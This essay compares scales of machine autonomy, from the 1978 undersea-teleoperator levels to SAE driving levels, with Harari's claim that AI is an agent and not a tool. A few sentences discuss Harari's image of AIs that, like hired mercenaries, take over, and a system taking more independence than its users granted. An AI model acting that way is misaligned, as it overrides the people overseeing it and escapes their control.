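# Levels of machine autonomy and the claim that AI is an agent, not a tool

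## The claim that AI is an agent and not a tool

Levels of automation, or levels of autonomy, are steps on a scale of how much a machine does without human help. Engineers have used such scales since 1978, first for undersea robots and then for cars, and researchers have made them for general AI systems since 2023.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the author of *Sapiens*, argues that every earlier technology was a tool, whereas AI is an agent, which makes its own decisions. This popular claim is binary because it divides technologies into tools and agents, with no levels of autonomy in between.

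Describing machine autonomy in levels appears to conflict with the claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. If autonomy increases in steps, it is unclear which step turns a tool into an agent, and if one step does, a scale with five or ten of them may obscure the only one that matters. Whether the two views really conflict depends on exactly what the claim means, and Harari has not always stated it the same way.

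### Harari's wording from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Harari still called AI a tool, but he already treated it as different in kind from other inventions. At the CogX festival in London, he described it as "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). He contrasted it with the atom bomb, which could not decide anything, since a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He also said AI was fundamentally different from any other invention, including nuclear weapons and the printing press.

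In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, Harari calls AI the "first technology in history" able to make decisions and come up with new ideas on its own. He argues that earlier inventions, however powerful, gave power to humans because humans still decided how to use them. He calls knives and bombs "dumb tools" because they cannot process information and so cannot decide whom to kill. AI, he argues, can process information by itself, so it can take a human's place in making decisions. He concludes, "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent."

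This version added a second ability, creating new ideas, with its own examples. Gramophones played music but could not compose it, and microscopes revealed cells but could not synthesise drugs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, Harari made the same point about Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but not write a commentary on it. He mentioned both abilities together again in an interview with the IMF's magazine (2024).

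A program can make decisions without inventing anything, though. In *Nexus*, Harari mentions computers that already decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison sentence, and turning down a mortgage requires no invention. A program can also compose a symphony on request and leave every decision about the music's use to the person who asked. Harari's definitions of a tool and an agent rely on decision-making. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País, he told Jiménez Barca (2026) that a tool is something in your hands that you fully control and that makes no decisions, while an agent is "an entity that makes decisions". His example was an armed drone with AI that could choose which of two buildings to hit. He then added invention as a further thing that AI does.

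The best-known illustration comes from the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari said that AI is "not just another tool" but an agent that can learn, change and make decisions by itself. He said that a person with a knife chooses whether to cut salad or murder someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" which to do. The image fits the claim rather badly, because a knife that can decide is still a knife, and "not just another tool" can easily mean an unusual tool, which is close to what Harari said in 2023. He was firmer later in the session, when he said that leaders think they can simply use AIs as tools, but that AIs are agents if they can think. He compared them to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a king of the Britons hired and who then took over the country.

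In the same talk, Harari said that AIs are not persons and that there is no evidence so far that they feel anything. His claim that AI is an agent and not a tool therefore does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

Harari's definition of a tool has changed more than his definition of an agent. At a talk in Tokyo, summarised in Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), a tool was something we can decide whether or not to use. In the July 2026 interview, it was something we fully control. In October 2026, in a conversation printed in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), Harari said "AIs are agents, not tools" and described a tool as something in our hands that empowers us. The same machine can be a tool by one of these definitions but not by another. A hospital can decide not to use an AI system, so the system is a tool by the Tokyo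 definition, whatever it decides once switched on. The control test is no clearer, since Harari also said in October that humans are for now "still in control". All the versions include the claim that AI makes decisions by itself, and this is the fairest reading of what he means by an agent.

### The reply that AI is a tool

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Harari directly in *AI is not an agent* (2025). Margaryan quotes the claim as Harari made it on the American television programme The Daily Show and calls it an erroneous but increasingly dominant way of thinking. Margaryan describes three framings of AI: as a competitor to humans, a collaborator, and a tool. Harari's remark falls under the first.

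Margaryan defends the third, arguing that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct, and reflect on it, and that machines cannot currently do these things. Margaryan also rejects the collaborator framing, because collaborators need a similar status, including comparable moral responsibility, and present AI systems lack it.

Competitors and collaborators are both agents, so Margaryan's three framings amount to the same choice that Harari offers, between agent and tool. Unlike Harari, Margaryan classifies AI as a tool, though the word "currently" leaves open that a future machine could be an agent.

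Harari and Margaryan disagree partly about what "agent" means. Harari requires only that the thing make decisions, while Margaryan requires forethought and self-reflection. A program that refuses a mortgage could be an agent by Harari's standard and a tool by Margaryan's, even if they agree about everything the program does. Margaryan also advises in reply that AI *should* remain firmly under human control. Harari wants this too, and one can share that aim whether AI is an agent or a tool.

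### The view that autonomy comes in degrees

People who build and study AI systems often start from a third position, that the useful question is how much independence a system has. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five levels of autonomy based on the user's role, which ranges from direct control to light supervision.

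The vocabulary of Feng and colleagues can mislead readers of Harari. In the software industry, an "AI agent" is a type of product. Feng and colleagues describe it as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, such as clicking a button on a web page. "Tools" are the pieces of software the agent uses to take those actions. A company that sells an agent in this sense has not taken a side on whether AI is an agent or a tool in Harari's sense.

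Levels of autonomy form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring how far apart the ranks are. Restaurant menus use such a scale when they mark dishes with one, two or three chillies. A two-chilli curry is hotter than a one-chilli curry, but not necessarily twice as hot, and a three-chilli curry may be far hotter than either. An average of the marks would mean very little, and a dish with two chillies in one restaurant might get three next door. The same cautions apply to machines. A system at level 4 has more autonomy than a system at level 2, but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from level 3 to level 4 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2.

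A cut-point is a line between two kinds that people can draw wherever it suits them on a scale. A diner who never orders anything above two chillies has chosen one. Harari's line between tools and agents might be a cut-point, or it might follow a real break that is hard to see because the levels are evenly numbered. We cannot tell which from the numbering alone.

### Automation, autonomy, agency and capability

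Automation, autonomy and capability are close in everyday speech, but they need to be kept apart. Automation is a machine doing something that a person did or could do. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of how independently it operates. A dishwasher, for example, automates the washing-up. Its autonomy lets it run for an hour with nobody in the kitchen, and its capability is how well it cleans the plates.

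Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on an environment. Accounts differ on what else it requires. Margaryan sets demanding conditions, while Feng and colleagues require only the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely to mean any impetus for action, so that the word can apply to software. They acknowledge that some people deny that artificial agents can truly intend anything.

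They compare two imaginary agents to show that agency and autonomy can vary separately. The first can only use a calculator program, so its agency is low. But it runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of calculations without supervision, so its autonomy is high. The second has many tools and could do a great deal with them, but it keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing. It has more agency than the first agent but less autonomy.

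Capability is also separate from autonomy. An agent that does very well on standard tests has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can work alone if the task is simple and well defined. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision. Developers can give the same model more or less independence without changing its tools or environment.

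Harari's phrase "make decisions by itself" combines agency (making decisions) with autonomy (doing so "by itself"). The calculator agent works by itself but has almost nothing to decide, while the agent with many tools has plenty to decide but does not decide it alone. It is not obvious which is closer to Harari's deciding knife, though the calculator agent would score higher on a rating of autonomy alone.

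The "user" in Feng and colleagues' definition may be another AI system, so an agent that constantly asks a supervising program for approval would get a low autonomy rating even if no person were involved. The definition also covers only granted autonomy, the independence that designers or users give a system, whereas Harari's story of the mercenaries is about independence taken against instructions. A system with little granted autonomy could still, in principle, take more than its users gave it, and a rating of the design would not reveal this.

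### From a rating to a verdict on the claim

Judging the claim that AI is an agent and not a tool by these scales starts with choosing one, because they measure different things. Some concern who decides and who acts, others concern who must be ready to take over or what role the user keeps, and some rate several dimensions separately. The next step is to rate a particular system as people actually use it, since "AI" as a whole has no level and one model can have different levels in different products. The rating then has to be checked, because a level is of little use if it doesn't help predict how people and machines perform. It makes sense to ask whether the ratings bear on what Harari says only after these steps, and they may bear on only part of it.

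The binary claim has three parts, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The first is that tools and agents differ in kind, not merely in degree. Harari and Margaryan both accept this. Someone who thinks that autonomy comes in degrees may reject it but does not have to, because autonomy can come in degrees even if there is a sharp line between tools and agents.

The second part of the claim is that AI is an agent and not a tool, and Margaryan and Harari disagree about this. The answer may also vary by system, because Harari's examples range from programs that decide on mortgages to armed drones and AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016.

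The third part is that AI is the first technology to make decisions by itself. Harari limits this to technology because he thinks that other nonhuman things make decisions too. In *Nexus* he recalls his earlier book *Homo Deus*, in which animals, states and markets all absorb data and make decisions. At Davos he contrasted AI with corporations, rivers and gods that are legal persons but whose decisions are actually made by human executives or trustees. An earlier machine that made decisions by itself, in the same sense as AI does, would refute this part but not the other two. The sense of "decision" has to stay the same throughout, because a looser standard makes it easier for AI to count as an agent but also makes it more likely that an older machine was the first.

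## Rating a machine by who decides and who acts

The 1978 scale rates a machine by how it divides a job with a person. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report for the US Navy. A teleoperator is a vehicle with sensors or mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, which was difficult to do under the sea.

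### A robot on a slow link

A submersible without a cable has to exchange signals with its operator by sound, which is slow. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank calculated the delays for a vehicle about 5,000 feet away. A command took one second to arrive. The link carried 10,000 bits a second, so a coarse television picture of 80,000 bits took eight seconds to send. An operator who steered by the latest picture saw the seabed as it had been nine seconds earlier, and any correction took another second to reach the vehicle.

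Verplank simulated the problem on a computer. Operators used a joystick to guide a vehicle along two ridges on an artificial seabed. With only the delayed pictures, they could follow a ridge at very low speed, and one ridge took about five minutes. When the screen also showed a moving symbol that predicted where their commands would take the vehicle, they covered both ridges in three minutes. Verplank concluded that manual control was not feasible in these conditions without such an aid.

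Another remedy was to leave some decisions to the vehicle. Nobody in 1978 could build a robot to do unfamiliar undersea jobs entirely alone, so Sheridan and Verplank studied arrangements between full human control and full autonomy. The main one was supervisory control, in which a person sets a goal and a machine pursues it unaided for a while.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, tried this with a mechanical arm. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm's hand on the nut and gave a signal. The computer gave the nut half a turn, pulled to test whether it was free, and repeated this until it was. To dig, the operator decided when and where to use the shovel, and the computer did the scooping and emptying. Even with a perfect link to the arm, supervisory control did better than three of the four kinds of manual control tested.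 The fourth, which let the operator feel the forces on the arm, was slightly faster but led to more errors.

The digging arm is hard to classify as automated or not, since the person did half of the job and the computer did the other half. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explained that the levels were a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Harari's view is also either-or, but it is about agency rather than automation.

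### The ten levels

Suppose an undersea robot finds a leaking pipe, and closing any of several valves would stop the leak. The table applies the ten levels to this case, using the paraphrase of the 1978 scale in The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a set of slides for engineers of large technical systems.

| Level | What happens at the leak | What changes from the level below |
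|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything. | |
| 2 | The computer lists the valves that would stop the leak. The person picks one and closes it. | The computer finds the options. |
| 3 | The computer lists the valves and recommends one. The person picks one and closes it. | The computer makes a suggestion. |
| 4 | The computer picks a valve. The person closes it or declines to. | The computer selects, and the person only approves and acts. |
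| 5 | The computer picks a valve and closes it if the person approves. | The computer acts. |
| 6 | The computer picks a valve and closes it unless the person objects within, say, 30 seconds. | Silence counts as approval. |
| 7 | The computer picks a valve, closes it and then informs the person. | Nobody approves. The person finds out afterwards. |
| 8 | The computer does the same but informs the person only on request. | The person has to ask. |
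| 9 | The computer does the same and decides what to tell the person. | The computer controls the content of the report. |
| 10 | The computer does the same and also decides whether to tell the person anything. | The computer controls whether there is a report. |

Engineers have reworded the scale several times, mostly at its two ends. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), at the lowest level of the 1978 scale the person does the whole job until the computer carries out the decision. The lowest level on the slides includes less help from the computer. A list from 2000 ends with a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. Sheridan's *Automation as alien* (2014) gives a list with the same ending but only nine levels, so a machine at level 9 on one list can be at level 10 on another.

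The person gives up parts of the decision from level 1 to level 7, and after that gives up only information. A robot at level 10 picks its valve the same way as a robot at level 7 and differs only in what it reports, so the top of the scale is a poor guide to how much a machine decides.

The levels also help to locate Harari's phrase "make decisions by itself". The computer selects the action from level 4 upwards and carries it out from level 5 upwards, but up to level 5 it needs a person's approval. At level 6 the person can still object, and at level 7 the person learns of the action only afterwards. A sensible cut-point between tools and agents on this scale would be between levels 5 and 6 or between levels 6 and 7.

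### Rating four functions separately

A single number does not suit a machine that does one part of a job alone and leaves another part entirely to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four functions:

- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

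Each function can be rated anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different rating for each. The ten levels fit the third function best. For the others, a rough rating of "low" or "high" is often enough.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They proposed that designers judge each option first by its effect on the performance of the people involved, which later experiments measured, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

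TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, for example, rates high on acquiring information because it does so without any action from the pilot. About once a second it sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and it calculates their distance from the delay of the reply. It also rates high on analysis because it uses the distance and closing speed to calculate how soon each aircraft will be at its closest.

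If that moment is less than about half a minute away, TCAS selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb or a descent. It coordinates with the TCAS on the other aircraft so that the two do not both climb or both descend. A recorded voice then announces the manoeuvre in the cockpit. TCAS is at level 4 for choosing an action, since it selects the manoeuvre and the pilot decides whether to comply. The pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, so TCAS rates low on carrying out the action.

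Level 4 overstates the pilot's freedom, because international rules require pilots to follow the instruction at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The scale shows that a person makes the final decision, but not how much pressure that person is under to agree.

On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, which raises the fourth rating from low to high. This also raises the third rating to about level 6, because the pilot now has to intervene to prevent the manoeuvre. The two functions are not fully separate in practice, since the ten levels already depend partly on who acts.

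Sheridan described pressure to let software watch for developing collisions and alert the air traffic controller, who would then look at the screen and find a remedy. Like TCAS, such a system would rate high on acquiring and analysing information. But it would be at level 1 for choosing an action, and low for carrying it out, because the controller must contact the pilots, who must turn the aircraft. Sheridan asked whether a controller would have enough time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide and contact the pilots.

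### Thermostats, autopilots, torpedoes and guns

The levels mention a computer, but a machine's rating doesn't depend on how clever the computer is, or even on whether there is one. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standards, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Many machines much older than modern AI fit this definition, and we can rate them the same way.

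A traditional thermostat contains a strip made of two metals. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes an electrical contact and starts the boiler, and as the room warms, it bends back and stops the boiler. The thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with the householder's setting, selects on or off, and switches the boiler accordingly. It performs all four functions without a person, so it rates high on each.

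On the ten-level scale, the thermostat is at level 7 or above, depending on what it reports. A thermostat with a light that shows when the heating is on informs the householder, which puts it at level 7. A cheaper model without a light rates higher because it reports nothing, and its closest match on the 2000 list is level 10, where the machine ignores the human. On the 1978 list, the model without a light would probably be at level 8, because levels 9 and 10 require a machine that decides what to tell people, which a thermostat cannot do.

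An autopilot keeps an aircraft on a heading, altitude or route that the pilots have chosen. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early one that used gyroscopes to detect when the aircraft tilted and moved the control surfaces to level it. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, notes that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels of automation: flying by hand, using the autopilot under the crew's guidance for short periods, and using the autopilot with a flight management computer. On the ten-level scale, choosing the destination stays at level 1, but following a route is level 7, because the autopilot acts without asking and the instruments show what it is doing.

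People can miss a change even when an instrument shows it. In 2013 the pilot of Asiana flight 214 wanted to descend faster towards San Francisco and selected an autopilot mode that instead made the aircraft climb, because it was below the set altitude. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle then changed to a mode in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. The instruments displayed this change, which met the condition for level 7, but according to the accident report, which Sheridan quotes, none of the three crew members in the cockpit noticed it, and the aircraft struck the seawall.

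The Mark 24 homing torpedo, which American aircraft began to drop in 1943, is a more troubling case. It found submarines by sound. Four underwater microphones picked up the noise of a submarine's propeller, and the torpedo steered towards the side where the noise was loudest. If the microphones picked up no propeller noise, it circled until they did. The aircrew chose where and when to drop the torpedo, but then could not approve its target, call it off or get a report from it. That puts the torpedo at level 10 on the list from 2000. Under the FAA's standard, by contrast, designers of aviation systems should allow manual override and keep the user in command.

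Engineers in the 1970s considered homing simple. Verplank wrote that submersibles without cables could so far manage only simple automatic control, such as following a programmed path or homing in on a target. To navigate precisely and avoid obstacles, they still needed a person or much better automatic control.

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that US warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar searches for approaching objects and its computer works out from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship. The gun then aims and fires, and the radar checks whether it has destroyed the target. A person switches the automatic mode on and can order the gun to hold fire. The gun is at level 6 if that person has time to object, but a missile covers the last few kilometres in seconds, so the gun is often closer to level 7.

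Larger US warships also have Aegis, which links their radars to their missiles. The crew can make each decision to fire themselves, which is level 4 or 5, or select a mode in which Aegis fires at anything that meets criteria they entered in advance, which is level 6 or 7. A rating of Aegis therefore means little unless it specifies the mode.

| Machine | What a person decides beforehand | What the machine selects | Level of that selection |
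|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature | When to heat | 7 to 10, depending on the list and on reporting |
| Autopilot | The heading, altitude or route | How to move the control surfaces | 7 |
| Mark 24 torpedo | Where and when to drop it | Which way to steer, and so what to hit | 10 |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | When to switch it on | What to fire at, and when | 6 or 7 |

The ratings apply only to the selections in the third column. If we rated the whole task of heating a home, including the choice of temperature, the thermostat would drop several levels, because the householder makes that choice. Brooks and Sheridan's digging arm raised the same difficulty, because the computer did the scooping alone but had no part in deciding where to dig. Anyone who rates a machine must first say which decision they are rating.

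### Division of labour and difficulty

A bent strip of metal can rank above a radar-guided gun on these ratings. That ranking is not an error, because the scale measures only how a person and a machine divide a decision. How difficult the decision is, and how many kinds of decision the machine can make, is a separate dimension.

Modern software can rank low for the same reason. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to programs that help people explore data in charts, where both the user and the software can take the next step. The review found only five of the ten levels in use, the highest being level 7, in which the program acts autonomously and informs the human. None of these programs ranks above a thermostat with a light, even though they may have to judge which of many charts would reveal something useful.

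The scale measures autonomy, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of intelligence. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists the ten levels and describes the highest as "a fully intelligent entity that operates without human supervision". The description is right about supervision, but nothing in the levels requires intelligence. The Mark 24 torpedo operated without supervision and was not intelligent. Anyone who cites a high level as proof that an AI system is an agent would also have to count the torpedo as one.

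A scale that grades the machine's response ranks the machines differently. *Viewpoint* (2018), an article on AI and labour, uses a ladder of 20 levels. Level 12 covers machines that change speed, position or direction according to a measurement, which describes a homing torpedo almost perfectly. Level 14 covers machines that identify and select an appropriate set of actions, which is closer to the Phalanx. Higher levels include machines that anticipate human needs, and the top of the ladder is for machines that create social needs and fulfil them. The article argues that machines become human-like only at the very top, and all four old machines rank far below that.

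### Whether AI was the first

If a decision is any choice between actions, and "by itself" means without a person's approval, AI was not the first technology to make decisions by itself. Sperry's autopilot did so in 1914, and the Mark 24 torpedo did in 1943.

The thermostat may seem an unfair example, since few people would say that it decides anything. The Mark 24 torpedo is a stronger example because it resembles Harari's armed drone choosing between two buildings. If an aircraft dropped a Mark 24 near two submarines, the torpedo would steer towards the one whose noise was louder at its microphones, and no person would make that choice. The Mark 24 also processed information, though very little, so it was not one of Harari's "dumb tools".

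A defender of the binary claim could reply that control matters more than the level of autonomy. Shneiderman (2020) argues that a system can have a lot of automation and a lot of human control at the same time. A thermostat has both, because the householder can turn it down at any moment. Harari's July 2026 definition of a tool is something that we fully control, so the thermostat would be a tool, and so would an autopilot that the pilots can disconnect. But the reply does not work for the torpedo, which nobody could control after its release.

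The defender could also say that the torpedo's designers made the decision when they built in the rule to steer towards the loudest noise. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay on the history of the field up to 1985, describes robots in much this way. A human supervisor gives the robot its goals and constraints, typically as rules of the form "if the sensors show this, do that", and the robot then carries out the task by itself. Sheridan suggested that the last role left to people might be to decide what is good, and knew of nobody who thought a computer could do that.

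This reply implies that all four old machines are tools, whatever their level, but it may imply the same about many AI systems. A bank that uses a program to decide on mortgages also sets the program's goal, which is to lend to people who will repay. If the torpedo is a tool because people set its goal, then so is the mortgage program, yet Harari gives it as an example of a computer that makes decisions.

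A defender could also reply that the old machines each made one narrow kind of decision, whereas AI can make many kinds. This is true of a chatbot, but AlphaGo could only play Go, and Harari counts it as an agent. Breadth also comes in degrees, so the defender would need to explain how much breadth makes a tool an agent.

The most promising reply is about learning, which Harari included in his Davos description of an agent. The engineers who built the Mark 24 could have worked out which way it would turn for any pattern of sound, because they had written the rule. When a program learns from past loans which applicants to refuse, nobody has written the rule, and the bank may struggle to explain a particular refusal. None of the four old machines learned in this way.

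If the defender relies on learning, however, the claim is only that AI is the first technology to make decisions by rules that nobody wrote, which is narrower than being the first to make decisions by itself. Mortgage programs that follow handwritten rules then count as tools again, even if they refuse the same applicants without consulting anyone, but a thermostat that learns when its owner is usually at home could count as an agent. The ten levels don't distinguish these cases, because a learned rule and a handwritten one get the same rating if the person has the same part in the decision.

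## Rating a vehicle by who must be ready to take over

The best-known scale of automation is for road vehicles. It rates a driving system mainly by what a person must do, or be ready to do, while the system is on. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, first published it in 2014 in document J3016. The scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, and car makers and newspapers are referring to it when they call a car "level 2" or "level 4".

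On the 1978 scale, a machine moves up when it no longer needs a person's approval. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) changes lanes and turns at junctions without waiting for approval, so it would be at level 6 or 7. On SAE's scale the same system is only at level 2, because the person in the driver's seat must constantly watch the road and correct the system's mistakes.

### The parts of driving

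SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels based on who controls the steering and speed, who watches the road, who responds if the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for, and how limited those conditions are.

Control of steering and speed counts only if it is sustained, meaning it continues and adjusts to events on the road. Adaptive cruise control counts because it keeps its distance from the car in front. Automatic emergency braking does not count, because it intervenes only for a moment. Old-fashioned cruise control is also excluded, because it holds a set speed even when the car in front slows down.

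Watching the road includes responding to what is there. The driver or the system has to detect a cyclist, recognise it as a cyclist and act accordingly. Adaptive cruise control does a little of this when it detects the car ahead, but it misses much that a driver has to notice.

The fallback is what happens when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. A person performing the fallback may drive on by hand, but a machine has to bring the car to a stable stop, for example by parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE calls this stop a minimal risk condition.

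The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The driving task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel, so even a level 5 car goes where somebody sends it. This is one reason SAE International advises against the word "autonomous". In law the word suggests self-government, but even the most advanced driving systems "obey the commands of users". This argument resembles the reply that a torpedo is a tool because people set its goal, and it would make every car on the scale a tool too.

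### Five questions that assign a level

The level follows from five questions, which have to come in this order:

1. Does the system control either the steering or the speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is at level 0.
2. Does it control both at the same time? If not, it is at level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is at level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is necessary? If not, it is at level 3.
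5. Does it work only in certain conditions? If so, it is at level 4. If it can drive wherever and whenever a typical human driver could, it is at level 5.

One example is a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. It steers, controls the speed and watches the other vehicles, so the first three answers are yes. When it reaches the scene of a crash, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who steers around the wreckage, so the fourth answer is no and the system is at level 3. It would still be at level 3 if it could park itself on the hard shoulder, because it would need the person on stretches without a hard shoulder.

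A level applies to the feature in use, not the car. One car may have adaptive cruise control at level 1, a motorway assistant at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and a parking feature at level 4. Driving with all of them off is level 0.

The manufacturer assigns the level. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", since no set of tests could establish conclusively which level a system has. The level expresses what the designers intend the system and the person to do. If the person in a level 3 car falls asleep, the system is still level 3 and the person still has a duty to respond. A level 4 system is still level 4 when a company tests it with an employee at the wheel who watches everything. A level is therefore no evidence that either the system or the person does the job well.

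### Why the steps are unequal

At levels 0, 1 and 2, the person is driving. According to SAE International's chart for the public (2022), the driver must constantly supervise all support features at these levels and steer, brake or accelerate as needed. A driver who goes from level 1 to level 2 gets help with a second control but has to watch the road just as closely.

Between levels 2 and 3, the duty to watch passes from the person to the machine. The person may look away but has to remain receptive, which is less demanding than watching. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even though they were not monitoring it. After alerting the person, a level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. Even without an alert, the person has to notice an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre that makes the car pull to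 one side.

At level 4, nobody has to be receptive to a request to take over. The person in the driver's seat becomes a passenger who can sleep, and the car may not need anyone in it. If the system reaches the end of a motorway and the passenger doesn't wake up to take over, it has to stop the car safely by itself.

Levels 4 and 5 divide the work between person and car in the same way, but level 5 covers more conditions. A level 5 car can drive in any place, weather or time of day that a reasonably skilled human driver could manage, so it may still pull over in a flood or a blinding snowstorm. A passenger who never leaves the area where a level 4 taxi works would notice no difference. For engineers, though, level 5 could be the hardest step, because the system would have to cope with every road in its part of the world.

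The last step differs from the others because it changes the conditions in which a system can drive, not the system's role. SAE International acknowledges that role and conditions are separate dimensions, which the levels combine "for simplicity". An accurate description of a system therefore needs both its level and its operational design domain.

A vehicle rated at a lower level can have a harder driving task. Driverless airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks with barriers that keep everything else away. A level 3 system that drives on open roads in the rain has a far harder task.

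### Whether the levels are a ranking

Although the levels are numbered, the 2021 edition describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", which means that the numbers only name the levels, as bus numbers name routes. SAE International adds that the levels imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment, and that nobody should use fractions such as 2.5.

The five questions still put the levels in order. Each yes to the first four gives the machine another job and takes none away, and a yes to the fifth removes the limits on where it does them. The levels therefore form an ordinal scale of how much of the driving a system takes over. SAE is right that they don't rank how good or advanced the system is, as the airport shuttle shows.

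SAE replaced the 2021 edition with a revision in September 2026. The matching international document had been under revision since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body. The summary of SAE International's new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), still defines the levels by the roles of the person and the system and does not present them as a ranking by merit.

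The main visible change is in the short descriptions. In 2021, levels 2 to 5 were "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" driving automation, which suggests a ranking. The new descriptions focus on the person's role. Level 2 is now support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and level 3 is automated driving in which a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. At level 4, no human driving is necessary "to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these phrases are not the definitions, but they make it much clearer to a buyer what to do.

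### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can follow a route through a city, stop at traffic lights and turn across traffic. The answer to the first two questions is clearly yes, but the answer to the third is no, because Tesla requires the driver to keep watching and to take over at once when the system makes a mistake. It is therefore level 2, like much simpler systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. In an interview published by SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind J3016 also put Tesla's older Autopilot at level 2.

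The system may go a long time without needing a correction, but this doesn't raise its level, because the driver can't know in advance which junction it will get wrong. Tesla reported about 1.1 million active users of Full Self-Driving at the end of 2025, and they were all still responsible for driving.

Some people find the rating too low because Tesla has long said that it wants its cars to drive without supervision. Under SAE's rule, a level 4 design stays at level 4 while a test driver supervises it, so one could argue that Tesla's customers are in effect test drivers. The rating depends on whether it applies to the product Tesla sells today or the one it hopes to sell later. Rating the current product is more useful to the driver, who needs to know whether to watch the road now.

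Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, which needs its own rating because a passenger who hails a taxi has not agreed to supervise it. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, put Tesla's Houston zone at about 250 square miles in late October.

### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, as an option on its S-Class and EQS saloons. The system drove the car in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and from 2025 at up to 95. While it was driving, the driver could watch a film on the car's screen. Its operational design domain was narrow, because it needed clear weather and would not work in tunnels or roadworks.

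When Drive Pilot was about to leave these conditions, it gave the driver ten seconds to take over. If the driver did nothing, it braked to a stop with the hazard lights on. Drive Pilot was at level 3 because it depended on a driver who was awake and would respond, and the stop was a precaution in case the driver failed to. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it towards the level, even though it resembles the fallback by the machine at level 4.

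In January 2026 Mercedes paused the level 3 option and left it out of the revised S-Class, after few customers had bought it and its costs had stayed high. It focused instead on MB.Drive Assist Pro, a level 2 system that works on many more roads, including city streets. A buyer who commutes through a city might well prefer the level 2 system, even though they have to watch the road the whole time.

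### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the system as level 4, with no human driving from inside the car or remotely. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026.

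Waymo's robotaxi service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo says little about the size of its fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that total at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them in the San Francisco area.

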